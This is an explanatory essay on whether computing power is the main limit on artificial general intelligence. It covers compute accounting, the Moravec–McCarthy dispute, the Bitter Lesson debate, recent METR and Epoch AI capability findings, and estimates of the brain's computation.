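# Is computing power the main limit on artificial general intelligence? How to test the claim, and how to find out what large computers are used for

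## What it means for computing power to be the main limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. No existing system can do this, and AI researchers have disagreed since at least 1955 about what is missing. Some think machines don't have enough computing power ("compute"). Others think machines are fast enough, or soon will be, but that nobody knows how to program them to be generally intelligent. Counting chips and data centres is very useful for forecasting AGI if compute is the main limit, but much less useful if the main limit is knowing how to program the machines.

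People on both sides tend to run together three different claims:

- The hardware floor claim: existing computers are too weak for AGI, whatever program they run.
- The scaling claim: at present, more compute would add more ability than better methods would.
- The research bottleneck claim: researchers would find better methods faster if they had more compute.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose an AGI program could run on a single rack of today's chips, but researchers can find it only by testing thousands of ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. Then the hardware floor claim is false and the research bottleneck claim is true. Or suppose AGI needs a machine a thousand times larger than any in existence. Then the hardware floor claim is true, but the scaling claim is still false if, for the next few years, a better training method would add more ability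 than another data centre. Evidence that today's machines outpace the human brain counts against the hardware floor claim but not the other two.

### How engineers count compute

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), much as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour.

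The rate is often measured against the H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on some 500 large AI machines. The leading one in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. Its 200,000 chips of the H100 family had a combined rate of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a fairly coarse number format common in AI, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. That per-chip capacity is one H100-equivalent (H100e), whatever chips supply it.

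These are advertised maximum rates, and real programs run slower. Take 100,000 H100s working for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and assume that they reach 40% of their peak:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 s ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The 40% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so at 20% the same month yields 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would also reach 10^26 FLOP if they ran for ten months, so the machine's size cannot be determined from total FLOP alone.

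A FLOP/s figure also leaves out memory. An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters, which a chip has to fetch from memory before it can calculate with them. An H100 can read roughly 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its own memory while performing up to 10^15 operations, so it needs to do about 300 operations on every byte to stay busy. When a model writes a reply to one user, the chip does only about one operation per byte, because each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Operators get round this by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the memory serves hundreds of replies. A model too large for one chip's memory needs several chips, and the links between chips, which are slower than the memory, can then limit its speed. Two machines with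 the same FLOP/s can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do, and "too weak" may mean too little memory or too slow a network.

AI developers use compute in three main ways. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters using very large amounts of data, and the final training run is the one that produces the released version. Experiments are trial runs that researchers use to compare ideas, many of which fail. Inference is running a finished model, mostly for customers.

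### What would count as evidence

One working AGI on existing machines would refute the hardware floor claim. Failed programs can't confirm it, because a better program might have succeeded. Supporters need an argument that no program could do the work with fewer than some number of operations. Mathematicians can prove such lower bounds for narrow problems like sorting a list, but no one can state "nearly all the intellectual work people can do" that precisely. People instead estimate how much the brain computes. That amount is enough for the work, but a more efficient program might need less. So a low estimate, if it is right, counts against the claim, while a high one does little to support it.

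The claim also has to specify a date and a computer. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, so a hardware floor claim that was true in 2019 may be false now. A computer could also be powerful enough to run an AGI that someone else had produced but far too weak to train one.

Testing the scaling claim means comparing two kinds of gain. In the cleanest test, researchers would run an old method and a new one, each on a small and a large amount of compute. Here are some invented scores:

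| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 45 | 70 |

Suppose that more compute alone adds 10 points, a new method alone adds 5, and the two together add 30. Half of the combined gain appears only when both change, so the larger gain from compute alone is weaker support for the scaling claim than it seems. Some real methods may behave this way, with an advantage that grows as compute grows, and for them there is no clear answer to which mattered more. The answer also depends on how much compute is compared with how much method. Comparing a year's growth in compute with a year's new ideas could give a different result from comparing a dollar spent on chips with a dollar spent on researchers. Researchers often avoid part of this problem by converting better methods into the extra compute that would have had the same effect, a quantity called effective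 compute.

The ideal test of the research bottleneck claim would give half of all AI research groups ten times as much compute, keep their staff the same and compare their progress with that of the other half. Nobody has run this experiment, so the next best test is to find a period when research labour grew quickly and see whether compute held progress back. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, may have provided such a case in 2026, as AI systems now do a good deal of its research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the company that autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports METR's conclusions that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and that there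 was no apparent bottleneck that would stop it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that this rules out the strongest form of the research bottleneck claim, on which extra labour achieves little without extra compute to match. Davidson still thinks compute may start to limit progress later. That seems about right, though even this modest conclusion rests on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible reading. The comparison also has a problem, because AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that adds a thousand of them adds compute as well as labour.

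A forecast that runs from compute to better methods to AGI depends on how much compute goes into AI research, and the total stock of chips is a poor measure of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that gathers data on AI, puts the capacity available to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training, and the rest to inference. A forecaster who treated all of it as research would overestimate research compute by about a factor of two. They would also overestimate its growth, because the research share was higher in 2024. Chip ownership is also a poor guide, since OpenAI rents nearly all the hardware it uses.

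### How close AI is to AGI

The three claims also depend on how demanding a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) one uses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says it is still unclear how to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI on ten mental abilities using tests that psychologists designed for people. On that scale GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%. The definition in terms of work is more demanding, because no well-educated adult can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A computer might therefore be powerful enough for AGI under one definition but not the other.

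METR uses a different yardstick, the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, so that METR can time them. An AI system then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

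P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon: the length at which the system succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours, since it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Nor does it mean that the system can do any two-hour job. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, a computer can mark them automatically, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of somebody who knows the project.

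As of December 2026, AI is very strong on work of this kind and less reliable where success is a matter of judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, however. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use. The staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), although Anthropic's Claude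 Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Epoch AI got a similar result with its own office work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked models by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the two best averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard for an employee.

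The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. It finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly all equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. It would therefore be a mistake to date AGI by extending the trend to tasks as long as a career. The trend also doesn't show what caused the progress, because compute and methods were improving at the same time. For the hardware floor claim, the models'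 successes are better evidence than their failures, because existing computers are evidently powerful enough for anything a model can already do, whereas poor judgment could come from too little compute or from the wrong training.

### Why sentience is a separate question

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses the word to mean the ability to consciously experience positive and negative states. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) splits this into two requirements, that a being is conscious and that some of its states are good or bad for it. A mind that was aware of colours and sounds but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would not be sentient in this sense.

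Researchers can test whether a system is an AGI by giving it work and marking the results, but no comparable test exists for whether it has experiences. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) describes an attempt to examine a language model's internal signals as it made choices involving pain and pleasure. The researchers found signals that tracked descriptions of both, and they could push the model's choices in the expected direction by altering its later layers. They concluded that this did not show that the model felt anything, since it could have learned the same associations from human writing.

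A system could therefore pass every test of AGI without showing whether it is sentient. Sentience without general intelligence is easier to picture, because a mouse can presumably feel pain but cannot write software. Sentience may require far less computation than AGI, or it may depend on living tissue, in which case no amount of computation would be enough. Finding out whether today's computers are powerful enough for AGI would not show whether they can feel.

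## The case for raw power and the case for understanding

In August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave artificial intelligence its name. The researchers granted that the computers of the day might be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They left the hardware floor claim open but expected more from better programs than from faster machines, which is the opposite of the scaling claim.

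The proposal also mentioned a way of solving problems that needs almost no understanding. If a machine can check whether an answer is right, it can try every possible answer in turn until one passes. The proposers rightly dismissed this as inefficient. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2^100 possible answers, or about 10^30. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Extra power therefore helps little with problems of this kind until somebody finds a way to skip most of the answers.

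### Moravec's argument for more power

Two decades later Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford who was trying to make computers see, argued the reverse. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed the field's disappointing progress on a shortage of computing power. The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is not a rare design, because it evolved several times in animals that are only distantly related.
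2. The computers of 1976 were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system.
3. Researchers who are short of power have to look for cheap methods, and these may not exist.
4. Researchers with plenty of power could start from crude methods that work, compare them by experiment and improve them.

If all four are true, the quickest way to intelligent machines is to build much more powerful computers, and Moravec thought engineers could close the gap within a decade.

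To support the first premise, Moravec pointed to octopuses, crows, dolphins, elephants and apes. He described a film in which a diver's team seals a lobster in a fishbowl with a cork. An octopus probes the bowl for a long time, then wraps three tentacles round it and one round the cork, and pulls. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was probably a small worm-like animal with a far simpler nervous system, so their large brains evolved separately. This is decent evidence that evolution can reach problem-solving by more than one route, but weaker evidence that people can reach it quickly, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years after the first nerve cells. Brain size is also a poor guide on its own. Moravec noted that elephants' brains are about six times the size of a human's and sperm whales' are the largest of all, yet neither animal has developed anything like human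 technology. He credited the difference to human culture, and even doubted that people were individually the cleverest animals.

The third and fourth premises rest on a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people struggled to build aircraft while engines were too weak for their weight. Once engines were strong enough, even clumsy aircraft flew, and engineers learned aerodynamics by improving them. Moravec summarised this as "With enough power anything will fly." He thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles because they had no engine.

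One of Moravec's own examples, human-powered flight, complicates this. He listed it among the heartbreakingly difficult cases, but the following year a cyclist pedalled an extremely light aircraft, the Gossamer Condor, round a figure-of-eight course. Its designers had found a way to fly on the little power a person can produce. They did so more than 70 years after the Wright brothers flew with a petrol engine, so the example also fits Moravec's claim that more power brings success sooner.

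Moravec also thought his colleagues overlooked the shortage of computing power because they feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. He thought they also wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the credit goes to whoever finds the laws. He may have been right about some of them, but their motives have no bearing on whether their programs would have worked on faster machines.

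### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the first-named author of the Dartmouth proposal, directed Stanford's AI laboratory at the time and answered within the month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

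These three statements are consistent, because a 1976 computer might be able to run an intelligent program that nobody could discover without a much faster computer. McCarthy rejected the hardware floor claim and was open to the research bottleneck claim.

The most damaging comment came from McCarthy, who called Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false" and offered a check. By Moravec's own estimates, the standard research computer would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one large image as fully as a person's visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine would need only about nine hours. If anyone had known a brute-force method for vision, they could have shown it working slowly. A slow computer with enough memory can run any program a fast one can,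 so slowness alone doesn't explain why nobody had a working program to show.

This is a good argument against the idea that researchers already had the answer and were waiting for the hardware, but a much weaker one against the idea that they needed the hardware to find the answer. Someone who had to try 500 versions of a program on a single test image, at nearly two days each, would need two and a half years. A program that had to learn from a million images would take about 5,000 years at that rate, and the method that eventually transformed computer vision learned from more than a million photographs. So McCarthy was right that no one had a brute-force recipe for vision in 1976, and Moravec was right that a lack of computing power was holding back the search for one.

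### How the dispute played out in games, speech and vision

Chess was the first real test of raw power against understanding. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) reports that a program from Northwestern University won the 1977 Minnesota Open against expert players, running on a machine about 20 times faster than earlier chess computers. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations on specially built chips. Most computer-chess researchers had instead been trying to capture how people understand the game.

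Those researchers complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. They were right on the first point about Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Its victory was also a less pure test of brute force than it looked, because its programmers had put a good deal of chess knowledge into the rules that scored each position, some of it with help from grandmasters.

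According to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), speech recognition and Go followed a similar course. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used statistical models, which needed much more calculation, and the statistical models won. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid large searches by using human knowledge of the game. Programs reached the top only after their makers combined search with learning, including from games the programs played against themselves.

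AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without human openings or strategy, suggests that a strong chess program doesn't need human knowledge of the game. It had a new method as well as a great deal of compute for training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute, although Econlib's early 2026 balance sheet on Sutton's essay calls games a clean natural experiment and gives AlphaZero as the example. During a game, AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second than the best conventional chess programs and made up for this by judging each position better.

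Moravec had first noticed the shortage in computer vision, and that field changed after 2012. That year a program called AlexNet entered a yearly contest to label photographs and had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Researchers had been working on such networks since before the Dartmouth proposal, which had a section on them. AlexNet learned from more than a million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips that were fast enough for the job. Within a few years most of the field had dropped its hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

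### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, drew a general rule from these cases. His argument starts from the falling price of computation. A typical research project is short enough that the researcher can treat computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. This works for a while. But over a slightly longer period computers become far more powerful, and programs full of human knowledge are often too complicated to benefit. Simpler programs that can use the extra power overtake them. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could use almost unlimited computation.

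Sutton concluded that researchers should build programs that can make discoveries themselves, instead of building human discoveries into them. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who lost often knew the most about the problem.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His best example was AlexNet's own type of network. People designed the front end of these networks to handle the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. The technique, called convolution, applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose a layer takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and produces an output of the same size. If each output had a separate connection to every pixel, the layer would have to learn about 2.5 billion connection strengths, whereas a filter that looks at 3 by 3 pixels has nine. A network without convolution would also have to learn what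 a cat looks like in each part of the picture. Brooks thought that learning all this from scratch would multiply the computing needed by many orders of magnitude.

More broadly, Brooks complained that Sutton had miscounted the human contribution. People still had to choose the network's structure, decide how to train it, and collect and label the data. They were applying their ingenuity to different tasks, and a fair comparison should include that work along with the cost of electricity. Brooks also thought that networks still lacked some built-in knowledge. One network had read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no driver would make, because drivers know that stop signs are red.

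Events in the seven years since then have supported Sutton on some of these points more than on others. Brooks called it unsustainable to rely on training that only very large companies could afford, but those companies have so far sustained it while building much larger machines. Convolution also proved less essential than Brooks implied. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a network with far fewer built-in assumptions about images could do as well or better if it trained on enough pictures. Much as Sutton had said, an assumption that saves compute when compute is scarce can become a restriction when it is plentiful.

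Brooks's point about where the human work goes has held up better. An Econlib article makes a similar point about today's language models, which need people to rate their answers during training and to decide how to structure and use them. This probably doesn't contradict Sutton, though. A reader of the article objected that wanting better learning methods doesn't refute the Bitter Lesson, and the objection is reasonable because Sutton called for such methods himself. The practical problem, as a commenter on Brooks's post noted, is that designers need to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones, and it is not obvious how.

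The lesson may also have limits. Success is easy to check in all four of Sutton's cases, because a game has a winner and a recording or photograph has a correct label. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the limits of search and learning lie, and what to do beyond them. Current systems are weak on matters of judgment, which is some reason to take the question seriously. But the limits have moved before, since vision and everyday language were once beyond them.

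### How design and compute can both matter

Much of the argument between Sutton and Brooks disappears when a design is good because it makes good use of compute. Chess offers a case simple enough to work out. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that considers every possibility therefore examines 35 positions to look one move ahead, 35 × 35 to look two moves ahead, and so on, counting a move by either player as one. If it can examine *N* positions, it can look ahead about

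depth = log *N* / log 35

In the 1950s several people, McCarthy among them, thought of a way to skip lines of play that can't affect the program's choice. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it already has, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. This is alpha–beta pruning. The program still chooses the same move, and in the best case it examines only about the square root of the original number of positions, which doubles the depth it can reach. Rounded to whole moves, the results are as follows:

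| Moves ahead | One million positions | One trillion positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 4 | 8 |
| Search with ideal pruning | 8 | 16 |

Pruning adds four moves on the small machine and eight on the large one. With pruning, the small machine searches as far ahead as a machine a million times faster does without it. Supporters of raw power could attribute the 16-move program's success to its hardware, and supporters of understanding to its design, but removing either one reduces the depth to eight moves.

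AlexNet also depended on both convolution and fast chips, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, probably depends on both its architecture and fast chips too. In cases like these, there is no natural way to divide the gain between architecture and compute, so "architecture matters" and "compute matters" are not rival claims.

The same reasoning explains why the value of a bigger computer can change abruptly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described such a change in a comment recorded by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Karpathy recalled that in about 2011 algorithms seemed to be the constraint, and he wasn't sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. Then OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, described a system that got better at many practical tasks simply by being larger. Karpathy said better algorithms became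 "a bonus, not a necessity", though he added that this might not last. By 2024 he knew exactly what to do with ten times more compute and would have asked for more after that.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, remembers the earlier period differently. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could only give tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody, so the bottleneck was compute. Karpathy's recollection can still be right, because researchers can think they lack ideas when they actually lack the compute to find out which of their ideas are good. Convolutional networks had existed for more than 20 years by 2011, but most researchers had no reason to believe in them until someone tested them on a large enough computer.

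### What each side predicted

The Dartmouth proposers thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in one summer. When Moravec reviewed progress more than 20 years later, computers could do symbolic algebra, play chess at a good amateur level and follow English within a restricted grammar. The greatest disappointments were seeing, hearing and common sense, which people find easiest. If programming was the main obstacle, it was a far larger one than the proposers expected.

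Nobody has properly tested McCarthy's belief that the computers of 1976 could be intelligent. The standard research machine of the time could address about 262,000 words of memory. The programs that have come closest to general intelligence are language models with billions of parameters, which would not fit. A completely different program might be intelligent and still fit, but nobody has found one in 50 years. Most of the progress has come from much larger programs, so it would be surprising if McCarthy were right.

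Moravec's timing was badly wrong. In 1976 he thought the million-fold gap could close in a decade, and two years later he suggested that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) describes the explanation Moravec gave in 1998. From roughly 1960 to 1990, the typical AI researcher had only about one million instructions per second of computing power. Computers got better, but the number of researchers grew and funders kept their individual machines small. His new forecast was that affordable computers would match the brain by the 2020s.

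This later forecast has been much more accurate. AI improved dramatically once researchers had far more computing power, and the largest gains came at about the time Moravec expected suitable hardware. But the explanation for the earlier failure was convenient. In 1976 Moravec had written that computers were improving tenfold every five years while results stayed "embarrassingly sparse". Someone who believes in raw power can always blame a failure on machines that were too small, but that explanation means little unless they say beforehand how large a machine would be enough.

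### Where the main voices stand in 2025 and 2026

Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI models, is among Moravec's most enthusiastic followers. He designed specialised structures for computer vision until early 2021, when a simple system trained with vastly more compute did better than his own. He now believes in what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" and expects hardware over the next few years to bring more large gains. His experience is good evidence about one field, but it is a convert's anecdote, and he did not say how much of the simple system's success came from its design.

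New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) replied that compute is necessary but not sufficient, because large language models are a limited architecture. Econlib uses a model by the economist Joshua Gans to reach a milder version of this conclusion. In the model, more scale raises the average quality of an AI system's answers but leaves some surprising errors, which users tend to meet where they most need help. This matters for AGI, which has to be dependable as well as good on average. However, the model is theoretical and doesn't show that better training couldn't fix the remaining errors.

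Sutton has become a critic of large language models, which many people regard as the Bitter Lesson's greatest success. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now thinks that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and that training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate, is "a big mistake". His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people. This is broadly consistent with his 2019 essay, which warned against building in what people had already discovered. A language model learns mostly from text in which people wrote their discoveries down. But he now puts more emphasis on efficiency. Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the figure for the human brain that Brooks cited against Sutton in 2019.

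Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, has argued for years that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence and that machines need to learn how the physical world works. One of his arguments is that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. Sutskever told Patel that driving may be a special case, because evolution has given people excellent vision. He found it more telling that people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, though their ancestors never needed either. Patel remarked that models already outdo the average person at both, but he and Sutskever agreed that people are still better at learning. On this view, today's AI lacks some principle of learning, and LeCun's conclusion holds even if driving is a poor example. Sutskever also allowed that neurons may do more computing than most people think, in which case part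 of people's advantage would come from computing power rather than a better way of learning.

Sutskever accepts parts of both cases. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said that the field was returning to research "just with big computers". He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. The supply of training data is finite, and models generalise far worse than people. He advised looking for "a more productive way of using your compute", and admitted that it could be hard to say whether the result should count as scaling.

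Eight months later, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and access to NVIDIA's newest systems, which together would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever had already said in the interview that an idea can be shown to work with much less compute, and that more compute helps anyone who wants to build the very best system. SSI's explanation for the deal fits that sequence. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". SSI had no product at the time and has kept its research secret, so outsiders can't yet judge whether it was right.

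## Estimating how much computation a mind needs

Estimates of how much computation a mind needs usually start from the human brain. Nobody can measure the brain's speed directly in floating-point operations, because neurons don't perform them. Some researchers take a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scale up from the computation the computer uses. Others count the brain's parts and estimate the computation needed to imitate each one. Both approaches involve a lot of guesswork, and published estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^21 operations a second, a billionfold range.

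### Moravec's calculations

Moravec began with sight in 1976, because biologists had studied the early stages of vision in some detail. His unit of work was a simple operator, such as one that picks out edges, applied once to every point of a million-point picture. He reasoned as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres connect the eye to the brain, so each image has about a million points.
2. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one operator, so each image goes through about 1,000 operators.
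3. The eye can process about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operators a second.

The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture is about 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds. The gap in speed was therefore

10,000 operators per second × 160 seconds per operator = 1.6 million

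Moravec cut this to about 100,000, reasoning that a versatile computer wouldn't have to apply every operator to every part of every picture.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy wanted a bigger reduction than that. His figure of 160,000 seconds for a single picture comes from the same calculation, a thousand operators at 160 seconds each. His objection that a known method should therefore already be demonstrable exposes a gap in Moravec's estimate of speed without refuting it. Moravec had estimated how many operators the visual system applies without knowing which ones they are, and a computer that applied a thousand of the wrong ones wouldn't recognize anything in the picture.

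Moravec also tried counting neurons. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion of them and each can switch on or off every thousandth of a second, which allows up to 4 × 10^13 bits of change a second. The figure for a PDP-10 was at most about 10^7, so the ratio was again in the millions. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because neurons fire far less often than a thousand times a second, probably about once a second or less on average.

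By 1998 robots could see well enough to provide a better starting point. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared vision programs with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each report:

10^6 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

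The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice to scale by volume. By the paper's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12. Moravec explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by volume is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows whether a neuron ten times larger does ten times as much computing.

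Moravec thought Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the power, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

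Moravec forecast that a $1,000 machine would be able to perform 10^14 instructions a second in the 2020s. An H100 now performs about ten times as many operations a second, though it costs far more than $1,000 and its 16-bit operations are not quite comparable with his instructions. Moravec expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware, and *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which machines of this speed would start to rival people.

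### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares four methods and draws on his conversations with more than 30 experts. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) summarizes the main calculations. Like any estimates based on the brain, his estimates give an amount of computation that should be enough, which may be far more than the minimum.

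Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which means imitating the brain's cells closely enough to match its performance. On this approach, a process inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out or simplify the rest. Most of the signals are spikes, electrical pulses that pass from one neuron to another at junctions called synapses. One version of the sum, from the middle of Carlsmith's range, takes 10^14 synapses, assumes that a spike reaches each of them once a second, and allows 10 FLOP to calculate each spike's effect:

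10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 FLOP per spike = 10^15 FLOP/s

All three numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which together give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. To calculate when each neuron fires, he allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons, which gives the same range. He was less sure about learning, but thought it would probably fit within the range too, partly because many of its processes are slower than spikes.

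The functional method resembles Moravec's. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the network 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guessed how far the network falls short of human vision and how much of the brain does the equivalent work. If matching people takes 100 times more computation, and the brain devotes a thousandth of its capacity to the task, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. He described these guesses as "very made-up".

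Later estimates based on the retina are higher than Moravec's. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue, and scaling up from them gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. These estimates are higher partly because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. The networks may also use more computation than the task needs, so Carlsmith treated these figures as weak evidence.

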